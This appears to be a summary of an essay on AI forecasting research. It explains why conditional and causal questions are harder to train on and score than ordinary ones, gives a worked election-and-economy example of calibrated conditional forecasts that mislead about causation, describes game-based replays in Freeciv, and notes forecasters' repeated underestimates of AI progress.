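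Alexander (2026) argues in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers now need to learn how AI's performance declines when it moves from traditional forecasting questions, where it has succeeded, to other kinds. These include conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win the next election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters.

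Conditional questions also supply little training data, because each resolves only if its condition comes true. A question about a policy's effects, for example, never resolves if nobody adopts the policy. It takes 336 outcomes to tell a 70% forecast from a 60% one, so if each condition has a 10% chance of coming true, a developer needs about 3,360 questions.

A correct conditional forecast can still mislead someone choosing a policy. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be good or bad and will stay that way whoever wins the election. The opposition wins 80% of the time if the economy is bad and 40% if it is good. The economy will then be bad in 67% of the cases where the opposition wins and 25% of those where it loses. A model could be perfectly calibrated on both conditional questions and still lead a reader to think that electing the opposition harms the economy. Alexander suggests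 asking for forecasts under many combinations of circumstances. In this example, the 42-point difference disappears once the question specifies the current state of the economy.

A causal forecast about a real election never fully resolves, because no one can observe what would have happened if the other side had won. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on many times. They can then see how often each outcome occurs and score a forecast against that frequency instead of a single result. Alexander accepts that the real world is harder to forecast than a game, but sees no obvious reason why the gap between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts should differ between the two.

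Forecasters with excellent records on elections and prices can also be too confident about a field that is changing unusually fast, such as AI. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year. AI did solve one. Even a well-calibrated forecaster will sometimes miss like this, but Alexander says that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Those errors probably share a cause, so they are weaker evidence of overconfidence than the same number of unrelated errors.
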